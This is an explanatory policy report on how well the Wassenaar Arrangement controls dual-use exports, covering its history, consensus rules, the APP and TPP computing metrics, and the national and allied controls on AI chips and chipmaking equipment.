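# How well the Wassenaar Arrangement works, and its limits for controlling AI compute

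## What the Wassenaar Arrangement does and how its success can be judged

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on the export of conventional arms and dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its members keep a common control list and undertake to require an export licence for everything on it, but each member decides for itself whether to grant the licence. It is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators reached agreement in December 1995. A small secretariat works in Vienna, where the members normally meet each December in a plenary that makes all decisions by consensus.

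The list has one part for munitions and one for dual-use items. The dual-use part has nine categories, ranging from special materials to aerospace. Two of them, electronics and computers, are relevant to AI compute, which means the processing power needed to train and run AI models and the hardware that supplies it.

### From CoCom to the arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China between 1950 and 1994. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, describes how CoCom worked. Its members agreed on control lists, as Wassenaar members do now, but never published them, so scholars had to reconstruct the contents by comparing different countries' regulations. A member needed the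 consent of all the others to sell one of the most tightly controlled items to a proscribed country. The United States asked for more of these exceptions than any other member and also vetoed more of them. Under CoCom's no-undercut rule, once one member had refused a licence for a product to a particular country, no other member could grant it.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of the allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia and its neighbours into the world economy. According to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the 17 CoCom members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Governments went on applying the old lists nationally while they negotiated a successor. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. The first plenary, in April 1996,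 stopped without consensus. The members resumed it in July and agreed on the founding document, the Initial Elements. The new control lists took effect that November, with 33 states taking part. Nine more have joined since, most recently India, which the members agreed to admit in December 2017.

Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, finds that the Wassenaar Arrangement was designed for two purposes. Its founders wanted to keep advanced military technology from a few "rogue" states, in practice Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and they hoped that membership would draw the formerly communist countries towards Western norms. Hardly anyone was thinking about how to contain a large and sophisticated rival.

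The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, points out in *Wassenaar Arrangement* that the arrangement has no treaty behind it and therefore no formal means of enforcing compliance. Its predecessor, CoCom, had no treaty either. Wassenaar did drop CoCom's veto over individual exports, its no-undercut rule and its named adversary. The Initial Elements say the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". NTI says members also lost their veto over the control list, but the Initial Elements require consensus for all decisions, so a single member can still block a new entry, as Russia has done.

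In exchange, the members got a broader and more open arrangement. They publish the control list, and governments outside the arrangement copy from it. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, called the lists "a public good" in August 2026 and counted 45 partner countries with which it holds regular discussions (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, a speech to the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty). Including as many arms exporters as possible, Russia among them, helps limit what Iran or a terrorist group might buy. Broad membership is a handicap when the concern is a great power, because the members will not agree on who the threat is.

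### One item, four steps

Suppose that the Dutch government wants controls on a new kind of lithography machine, the tool that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light.

Dutch experts consult industry, draft a proposed entry and take it to the Experts Group, where specialists from all the members work on the control list. According to seminar slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the tests are whether the item is a key element of some conventional military capability, whether buyers can get it from suppliers elsewhere, whether the drafters can specify it objectively, and whether a control on it would be enforceable. If no member objects, the plenary adopts the entry in December. The entry identifies the machine by its technical parameters, not by its maker, so a rival product with the same performance falls under the same control.

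A list entry has no legal force in a member state until that state writes it into national law, and not all members view this duty the same way. The Initial Elements commit members to control every item on the lists, but a footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2015 edition records that Russia and Ukraine view the dual-use list as a reference list to help select goods for control.

When a chipmaker in a non-member country orders the machine, the manufacturer applies to the Dutch government for a licence. The Dutch government decides alone, under a principle called national discretion. The Initial Elements make the decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". If the Dutch refuse, Japan can still license an equivalent machine to the same customer.

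Finally, members exchange information about exports, but only those to non-members, and the exchange depends on the item's tier in the control list. The Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List are tiers above the basic Dual-Use List.

| | Basic Dual-Use List | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Licence refused | Totals, twice a year | Case by case, within 30 days if possible and 60 at most, with the buyer's name and the reason |
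| Licence granted | No report | Totals by item and destination, twice a year |
| Licence granted after another member refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years | No report | Notice to all members, within 30 days if possible and 60 at most |

If the lithography machine is on the basic list and the Dutch approve the sale, they need not tell the other members through this channel. Even for sensitive items, a member that undercuts another's refusal gives notice only after approving the sale. Casey describes a duty to consult the refusing government beforehand, but the Initial Elements contain only the later notification. All the information exchanged is confidential, so nobody outside the member governments can check the pattern of licences against the list.

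*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, concludes that the arrangement is essentially a forum for exchanging information. It does slightly more than that, because once a control-list entry is in national law, a company that ships without a licence commits an offence, and the government can stop sales it previously had no power to stop. But the paper is right that nothing in the arrangement obliges the government to use that power.

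### The hardware at stake

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs them, and TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. TSMC depends on chipmaking equipment, the machines that manufacture, inspect and test semiconductors. It buys this equipment from a few firms: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools.

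A stage with so few suppliers is a hardware chokepoint. If one firm makes a tool that every advanced factory needs, the government that licenses its exports can decide who builds such a factory. Refusing to export accelerators denies a buyer computing power now, while refusing to export the machines that make them prevents the buyer from making its own for years to come. A Pentagon advisory panel took the same view of technology exports to the Soviet Union in the Bucy Report of 1976, arguing that controls should focus more on design and manufacturing know-how than on finished products. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, now urge the United States to persuade its partners to support controls on the machines.

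Partners matter because many chipmaking tools, unlike EUV machines, have substitutes on the market. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes ASML's then chief executive as saying that Chinese customers could find alternatives in Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore for tools that deposit thin films on a wafer or measure the result. If no other government matches an American control on those tools, the control mostly moves orders to competitors.

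The arrangement's members do not control all the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan are members, but Taiwan is not. Singapore and Israel, which both have sizeable chip industries, are also outside the arrangement, as is China, the buyer that most of the current debate is about.

### What would count as success

CSIS described the arrangement in 2022 as "widely seen as outdated and ineffectual" at controlling sensitive technology. Whether that is fair depends on what its members set out to do. Their stated purpose is to promote transparency and greater responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use items, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations". They have never set a numerical threshold for such an accumulation. Instead, a paper they adopted in 1998 lists questions to consider, such as why the state wants the weapons, whether the quantities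 exceed its likely needs, and how the purchase would affect the balance of forces in the region. Because the paper is about conventional weapons, it would give a licensing officer little help in deciding how many AI accelerators are too many. The Initial Elements also rule out impeding "bona fide civil transactions", which include most chip sales.

So an evaluator who expects an embargo is applying a goal that the members never adopted and did not give themselves the means to achieve. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements for lessons about AI, lists the arrangement's core powers as coordinating policy and sharing best practices. The international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, by contrast, can send inspectors.

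This defence has limits, because the members also intended to cooperate in keeping sensitive dual-use items from military users if a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". The plan therefore included denial, provided the members shared the concern. It is also fair to ask whether the arrangement could help to restrain AI compute, which nobody designed it to do, but the answer would not show how well it has done its original job.

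The same three measures apply to both questions. One is coverage, meaning whether the control list includes the items that matter and adds them in time. Coverage matters because a gap in the list has also meant a gap in most allied governments' controls. *CoCom's Daughter* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022) observes that, until recently, allies controlled largely or only the items listed by the arrangement and its three sister regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons.

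Consistency is the extent to which members make similar licensing decisions. Even a perfect control list achieves little if one member approves exports that another refuses. According to CSIS, during Project 909, China's effort in the 1990s to build up its own chip production, Japanese, Dutch and German firms were selling China sensitive equipment before American regulators had finished discussing applications from American companies.

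Effect is whether the controls delayed the buyer's capability compared with what would have happened without them. Policymakers most want to know this, but it is the hardest thing to establish because nobody can observe the world without the controls. Even for CoCom, which had a veto, a single adversary and more than four decades of history to study, the estimates that Lind and Mastanduno collect are uncertain. The official who ran the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but he had a stake in the answer. Philip Hanson, the leading scholar of Soviet technology imports, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it did obtain mattered more than the embargo.

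The Wassenaar Arrangement's effect is even harder to isolate because its members use many other tools at the same time. Since 2022 the United States has restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on its own authority and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. In November 2026 it added the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that limits chip exports to overseas data centres renting out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where American officials see a high risk of diversion, the rerouting of a lawful export to a buyer who could not have obtained a licence. The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative on the chip supply chain that dates from December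 2025 and that ten more countries joined in June 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Buyers respond to controls by stockpiling, smuggling and paying for domestic substitutes. If a Chinese chipmaker falls two years behind its plans, no one can say how much of the delay was caused by an entry on the Wassenaar list.

The first two yardsticks help show whether the arrangement could have delayed anyone. If an item was missing from the list during the years that mattered, or if members licensed it freely, the arrangement is very unlikely to have directly delayed anyone. If members listed the item in time and all refused to license it, a delay is plausible, but this evidence would not show how long the delay was or whether the same governments would have refused anyway.

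## Agreeing the control list: consensus, thresholds and delay

Members agree changes to the control list once a year, at the December plenary. If a proposal isn't ready by then, or one delegation wants more time, it waits another year. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a CSIS paper from late 2024, estimated that adding a new technology can take up to three years. It attributed the delay to the single yearly plenary and the need for 42 governments to agree.

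Putting the decisions into national law then takes most of another year. The EU published the members' 2023 decisions in November 2024 and their 2024 decisions in November 2025 (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). The December 2025 decisions took effect in the EU on 20 November 2026, and Britain planned to follow in early December (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Notice to exporters 2026/24*, 2026). A slow entry can therefore take about four years from proposal to enforcement. Nvidia took about three years to go from its H100 accelerator to Blackwell Ultra, which does more than twice as many 8-bit calculations per second.

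### The veto also protects old controls

The consensus rule stops members from dropping controls that most of them no longer want, though critics usually complain that it stops new ones. President Bush (2002) told Congress in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* that in the winter of 2001–02 a majority wanted to remove all controls on general-purpose microprocessors and drastically relax those on computers. The experts discussed computers in November, held a special meeting on them in December and discussed them again in February, but did not reach consensus. Bush did not name the members who objected.

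In January 2002, with the talks deadlocked, the US administration announced higher limits of its own. It raised the limit for microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second, and the limit for computers going to a group of countries that included China and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000.

When members disagree, the existing text stays in force. This is a particular problem for computing hardware because the entries contain performance figures, which become outdated even if no government changes its policy. An office computer may reach a figure that only supercomputers reached a decade earlier.

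### Two ways to measure a computer

The arrangement measures computers by adjusted peak performance (APP). An exporter takes each processor in the machine, finds its peak speed on 64-bit arithmetic in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), multiplies that by a weight, and adds up the results:

APP = Σ (weight × 64-bit teraflops)

The weight used in Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is 0.9 for vector processors, a supercomputer design that applies one instruction to long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The current list covers computers above 70 WT, up from 0.75 WT when APP came into use in 2006.

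A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits. Engineers want that precision when they simulate an explosion or the airflow over a missile, so APP is a sensible measure for those uses. AI models can work with much less precise numbers, and accelerators now do most of their calculations at 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which APP does not count.

For AI accelerators the United States uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which the EU now uses too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) gives the formula:

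TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) doubles MacTOPS because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP, and leaves out any extra speed the chip gains by skipping zeros. A chip reaches the EU threshold of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 375 trillion at 16.

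The two measures can rank the same machines in opposite order. The calculation below compares a server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators (2022) to one with eight Nvidia B300s (Blackwell Ultra, 2025). The APP and TPP scores are calculated from the speeds in Nvidia's datasheets.

| | Eight H100s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed per chip | 67 teraflops | about 1.25 teraflops |
| APP of the server, at weight 0.3 | 161 WT | 3 WT |
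| Above the 70 WT threshold? | Yes | No |
| Fastest low-precision speed per chip | 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits | about 13,500 teraflops at 4 bits |
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | about 54,000 |

So the newer B300 server, though much better for AI, falls far below the arrangement's threshold for computers, while the older H100 server is well above it. This is true however the exporter reads the rules. If the calculation leaves out the H100's special matrix circuits, its server still scores 82 WT. If a licensing office treated accelerators as vector processors, every score would triple, but the B300 server would reach only 9 WT. The ordinary processors in each server would add a few more WT.

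Nvidia probably had commercial reasons for this. Circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up space on the chip that AI customers would rather have used for low-precision circuits. To fix the entry, the members would have to change what it measures rather than lower the threshold, because a threshold low enough to cover eight B300s would also cover some ordinary servers with no accelerators.

A TPP threshold would also become outdated. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. Governments that set their own thresholds also end up controlling different chips. The American rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), has its main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's older A100 scores 4,992, above the American threshold but below the European one.

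The Wassenaar list has an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits", but it sets no performance threshold. The EU did not rely on this entry to control AI accelerators. In the EU's copy of the list, a note under it refers exporters to a separate entry, based on total processing performance (TPP), that the arrangement's members have never adopted.

### Has Russia paralysed the list?

William Reinsch, who ran US export controls in the 1990s, wrote in 2023 that Russia's membership had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible" (CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2024) found that in 2023 the three export control regimes that include Russia struggled to agree on plenary statements, chairs and new categories of controlled items, but still held useful technical discussions and made incremental updates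 to their lists.

The plenaries since then support SIPRI's view. In December 2024 the members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders for 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). They also clarified an entry on chipmaking materials that covers wafers with a thin crystal layer grown on top. A year later they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which is only a summary, mentions no chips or chipmaking equipment. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

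Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the members could still agree on new controls for advanced chips. At the December 2021 plenary, they added software for designing gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Chipmakers are moving to this structure for their most advanced processors, and a handful of companies sell the design software. Russia did not block the entry, though it could have. The United States published its version of the control in August 2022. The first EU list update that the Commission adopted after the plenary appeared in January 2023.

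The members negotiate in confidence, so outsiders cannot count Russia's vetoes or separate them from other governments' objections. The best evidence is a European Commission memorandum attached to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), which attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to "the behaviour of Russia". It also says that EU states have made some commitments as members of the arrangement that its list does not yet include. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU updates dual-use control list*, describes the items concerned as "blocked at the multilateral level but supported by EU Member States". They include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

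The Commission is not a neutral source, and some of these proposals might have met other objections. Still, Reinsch's verdict is about right for the part of the list that matters most to AI, though too strong for the list as a whole. Experts can keep adjusting the entries for parachutes and cameras while the arrangement adds nothing on AI accelerators.

Since well before the war, the list has covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes every EUV tool. Russia can't remove this important entry on its own, because removals also require consensus.

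### Ways round the veto

Governments that wanted entries missing from the Wassenaar control list wrote them into their own law. According to CSIS, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Finland and Norway introduced or revised national controls between February and October 2024, many of them on semiconductors and quantum computing. These controls are plurilateral, meaning that willing states match one another's rules without waiting for every member to agree.

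Finland's list went furthest on AI compute. An unofficial English version, Aalto University's *National Control List* (2024), shows a threshold of TPP 6,000 from September 2024, fourteen months before the same figure took effect across the EU. The entry includes graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors and custom accelerators, according to a note.

The United States gave other governments a reason to copy its controls by offering them easier access to American goods. On 6 September 2024 it created a licence exception that lets exporters send 24 technologies to countries with equivalent controls without applying for individual licences. Eleven countries had introduced or announced such controls by late 2024, though not every country qualified for every technology.

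CSIS reports two worries about this approach. Officials need to know which companies currently make each technology, or they will leave an important supplier out of the group. And if partners do not match the American controls, the United States may go back to rules that apply to other countries' trade without their consent.

Separate national lists created a more immediate problem for the EU, because goods move freely between member states. A company could take an item from a country that controls it to one that doesn't and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's vice-president, cited this loophole when he argued for a single EU list. Businesses also disliked the separate lists, and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed to the difficulty smaller companies have with conflicting national rules.

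The obstacle was legal, because EU law lets the Commission amend the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or by treaty. Since the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted the new items, there seemed to be no commitment to follow. The member states solved this on 23 May 2025 by telling the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated that as sufficient and adopted the new entries in September. They took effect on 15 November.

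The entries are numbered in the 500s to distinguish them from internationally agreed entries. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, whatever its maker calls it, and 4A507 covers computers and assemblies that contain such chips. By the calculation above, the H100 and the B300 are both well above the threshold. AI accelerators therefore need a licence to leave the EU, even though the Wassenaar list has no equivalent entry. Because few companies make such chips in Europe, the entry probably matters most for re-exports of chips made elsewhere.

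The EU extended the series in November 2026. The new chipmaking entries cover equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks, for cleaning single wafers, and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the customs software company AEB. The update also added chips to 3A501. These include chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Neither source gives a performance threshold for the added chips.

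This route took less than six months from the member states' acceptance to law, compared with three years in Vienna, although national experts had already done much of the technical work. All 27 member states also supported it. If a future proposal divides them, the Commission will find it much harder to present the item as a shared commitment.

Export controls still differ between EU member states. Spain, the Netherlands and Finland had their own entries when the Commission published its compilation of national lists in July 2026, as Lester (2026) notes in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*. The Dutch entries concern chipmaking equipment and the Finnish ones high-performance chips. EU law lets other member states require a licence for items on these lists, which narrows the gaps.

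### Expelling Russia or starting smaller

The most direct remedy would be to continue the arrangement without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". This would keep the existing secretariat, experts and control list, on which many countries base their laws. Russia's conduct has also weakened the original case for including it. The founders hoped that membership would help to keep arms from states such as Iran and North Korea, but SIPRI records that by 2023 there were widespread allegations that Russia was obtaining weapons from North Korea.

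The Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Creating one would need Russia's consent, and CSIS sees no prospect of Russia leaving voluntarily, since membership gives it status and a veto over proposals that might harm it. Reinsch expects other members to oppose an expulsion as well, which would make it "Wassenaar minus three or four". The Europeans have instead kept Russia in the arrangement and adopted the controls it blocks among themselves, which needs no Wassenaar vote.

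Reinsch prefers "mini-regimes", one for each technology, made up only of the states that produce it. Fewer governments would have to agree, and they could meet whenever the technology changed. Mini-regimes could also include Taiwan, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States had in effect done this for chipmaking equipment by early 2023, when it reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands.

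There are serious objections to forming a new group. European governments worry that it would openly target China and damage their trade with it. Few governments want to build another institution, and abandoning the old one would disrupt every national law that refers to its list. Small regimes also suit some technologies better than others. Three or four governments can control exports of the most advanced chipmaking tools, but Reinsch himself warns that there may be many more producers to include if Washington extends its controls to other fields.

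The objection about China applies to almost any effective control on chips, whichever group agrees to it. The objection about existing laws applies only if the new groups replace the Wassenaar Arrangement. Producers of AI accelerators and chipmaking equipment could instead agree on TPP thresholds among themselves and leave the Wassenaar list in force for everything else.

A small group of countries that make this hardware would still need help from countries that make none of it, because a buyer can order through one of them. When Norway introduced its own controls in 2024, it said they would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to the Wassenaar Arrangement's without being members, and a small group would take years to win similar cooperation from non-members.

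## Licensing by each state: how the same list gives different results

Members must require a licence to export a listed item, but they don't have to refuse it. They also promise to hold back exports that would add to instability, but each relies on its own judgement, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two members can therefore treat the same buyer differently while both keeping the promise. For example, members had an informal understanding that exports to Iran deserved special scrutiny, but Russia's representative said his government considered Iran a "normal country".

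### GAO's study of China's chip industry

US Senator Fred Thompson asked GAO how the arrangement affected China's rapid acquisition of chipmaking technology. Between February 2001 and January 2002, GAO staff interviewed more than 170 people from companies, universities and governments, and toured chip plants in Shanghai and Tianjin. They also analysed US licensing records and the export data members had sent to the arrangement's secretariat since 1996.

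GAO measured progress by feature size, the width of the smallest structures a plant can print. In 1986 China's best plants printed features of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and American plants 1 micron. GAO estimated that by 2002 feature sizes had fallen to 0.18 microns in China and 0.13 in the United States. China's lag had shrunk from between seven and ten years to two years or less. Foreign companies supplied most of the improvement. Five of China's eight newest major plants were joint ventures with firms such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors owned all or part of the other three.

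These figures describe only the best plants. GAO's 2008 update, *Export Controls*, found that China's leading chipmaker was still about one generation behind the state of the art, but that only about 7 percent of the chips made in China were that advanced. Most were four to seven generations old.

The 2002 study concluded that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment, mainly because the United States was the only member concerned about the purchases. The control list covered equipment able to print features of about 0.5 microns or smaller, but European, Japanese and American officials were all licensing machines at least two generations more advanced than that. The sales went ahead because members approved them, not because the list left the equipment out.

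Members also shared no export information on 97 percent of the electronics entries, because only 4 of the 127 had any reporting arrangement for exports. The only type of chipmaking machine they reported grows thin crystal layers from metal-bearing gases, a process used for missile and satellite electronics. Even those reports contained too little detail to show what the buyer could make.

In May 1998, for example, the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell such a machine to a research institute in Hebei because it feared military use. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute an equivalent. The United States sent Germany a diplomatic protest but could do nothing more. A senior official of the arrangement told GAO that only a no-undercut rule could realistically relieve the pressure on governments to approve such exports.

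Lax allies were not the only weakness, because the United States also approved most applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China. From 1997 to 2000 it approved about 65 percent of them and returned most of the others without a decision. It refused 0.4 percent by value. American officials attached conditions to the licences, but in five years they had not checked any chipmaking equipment in China. American toolmakers told GAO of six sales they had lost to foreign rivals after a refusal, and GAO could verify two. In one of these, ETEC of California lost an order from SMIC, now China's leading chipmaker, because its licence took too long. SMIC bought a Swedish machine instead, and the Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

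The Commerce, Defense and State Departments rejected the GAO study's premise that American policy was to keep China two generations behind, and said officials judged each application on its merits. The Defense Department doubted that China had come so close, and all three departments said GAO had no evidence that the new plants helped China's military.

GAO replied that the under secretary in charge of export controls had described the two-generation practice in March 2001 and confirmed it in January 2002. The Commerce Department also said in its comments that it limited certain exports in this way. GAO pointed out that the Pentagon was relying partly on a study with data from 1997 to judge China's progress, while GAO's data came from Chinese plants in 2001. As evidence of military benefit, GAO cited a Pentagon official's testimony that a modern chip industry would support China's weapons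 programmes.

GAO had the stronger argument about American practice. Its evidence of military use was weaker, because it relied on an official's expectation rather than a Chinese-made chip found in a weapon. GAO also declined to speculate about what would have happened without the arrangement or American controls. The study therefore shows that members licensed freely, which makes a large delay unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one.

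### Late reports and uneven rules

Six months later, GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) examined the Wassenaar Arrangement and the three other multilateral export control regimes. About half of Wassenaar's members reported refusals late, and members met the deadlines only about 36 percent of the time. The secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete, so the exact percentage is doubtful. In each of the four regimes, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported a refusal. Some of them may have received few applications. Others, including Australia, France and Japan, privately discouraged exporters from applying when they expected to refuse, so there was no refusal to report and other governments got no warning about the buyer.

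Members also applied the list at different speeds. GAO found that some took up to a year to put changes into national law, though in its own example the United States took 15 months to finish adopting the changes of December 2000. The EU adopted the same changes within three months. Argentina joined the arrangement in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use exports until June 2000.

On high-performance computers, other members accused the United States of departing from the common position. In January 2002, the United States raised its own limit for China, India and Russia to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, while the list threshold was still 28,000. The members adopted the American figure that September.

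Neither the regimes nor the governments GAO contacted had agreed on criteria for judging success. GAO still credited the four regimes with setting international standards and helping to slow weapons programmes, but warned that governments used other tools at the same time. Most of its examples came from the nuclear, chemical and missile regimes. Its main example for Wassenaar was a set of guidelines on exporting shoulder-fired missiles. A former head of Wassenaar's secretariat admitted there had been "no spectacular results" but thought the situation would be worse without the arrangement.

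The State Department replied that GAO had found no shortcomings that mattered for nonproliferation. It said it knew of no case of a buyer exploiting a delay in adopting list changes. GAO answered that none of the regimes systematically tracked those delays, so the department could not show that they were harmless. Neither of GAO's 2002 studies compared the exports of members and non-members, so they do not show whether joining the arrangement changes what a state sells.

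### EUV: a listed machine and a Dutch decision

EUV lithography machines were on the control list, so the Dutch government could refuse a sale but did not have to. SMIC was due to receive its first machine in 2019. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (Miller, 2025) reports that the United States began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to restrict sales of these machines to SMIC, and that the Dutch blocked the delivery. ASML had no competitor, so SMIC could not turn to another supplier as the Hebei institute had.

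Miller estimates that SMIC would probably have bought many more EUV tools, with heavy state support, and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Instead China remained a marginal producer. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. In 2024 China had legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market.

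The estimate is plausible, but it assumes that SMIC would have learned to use the machines well and that Beijing would have paid for a large expansion. Samsung and Intel both had EUV tools and still fell behind TSMC. The Dutch refusal also can't be assumed to explain the whole shortfall, since the United States has restricted many other chipmaking tools since 2022. Still, this is the best evidence that a listed item, strictly licensed by the only country that supplies it, can hold back another country's production of AI compute. The list gave the Dutch government the legal power to refuse, which it decided to use as a result of a bilateral negotiation.

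### DUV: what China bought in the gaps

The list just missed the next-best machines. Immersion DUV tools, which print through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the list's wavelength test covers only shorter ones. A second test covers any tool that can print features of 45 nanometres or less according to this formula:

Smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

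Numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, is 1.35 in ASML's immersion tools. The result is about 50 nanometres, so the tools fall outside the entry. Chipmakers can still print much finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning.

Closing the gap required new national measures. The United States restricted advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and reached its understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in early 2023. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September.

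Chinese chipmakers used the interval to buy equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to customs data that the Financial Times analysed and CSIS cites. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase may have reflected ordinary expansion, but buyers had a strong reason to hurry.

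The Dutch rules of 2023 also left out older immersion models. Chen and Tozzi recount that Chinese firms stockpiled those too, until the Netherlands extended its controls in September 2024, and that the firms then used multi-patterning to make more advanced chips than the machines could otherwise print. Together, the two delays gave buyers nearly two years after the first American controls to buy machines.

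Even after 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan applied different policies. Chen and Tozzi describe the understanding between them as a countrywide ban on the most advanced DUV tools. CSIS describes a looser understanding, in which the Netherlands and Japan required licences but did not adopt a rule specific to China. The United States generally presumes it will refuse licences for controlled chips bound for China, whereas Japan reportedly planned no such presumption for its equipment.

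### Legal powers that allies lack

The United States can restrict much more than the items on a list. In March 2025, CSIS compared US powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The table adds one later change that Chen and Tozzi describe, Taiwan's commitment in a trade agreement to adopt the American rule on foreign-made goods.

| American power | What it allows | Position among allies |
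|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule | Controls goods made abroad with American technology or equipment | No meaningful equivalent in 2025; Taiwan has since agreed to adopt the rule |
| Entity List | Requires licences for sales to named companies | The EU relies on sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| US persons rule | Requires Americans to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even with foreign goods | Allies' export controls cover such services only for weapons of mass destruction |
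| Country-specific controls | Applies a restriction to the whole of China | None for advanced chips, except partly in Taiwan |

Without the first of these powers, a government can control an item and still lose track of the product. When Japan tightened licensing for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies legally moved production to subsidiaries there, which defeated much of the purpose of the tighter licensing.

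Legal powers explain only part of the difference. For their 2023 controls, the Netherlands relied on an existing EU provision and Japan on a 1949 law, so both could have acted earlier. CSIS concludes that willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter.

The most important remaining difference may be servicing. A lithography machine needs spare parts and regular maintenance, so restrictions on servicing can affect machines a buyer already owns. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to supply China with items and services that their American competitors could not.

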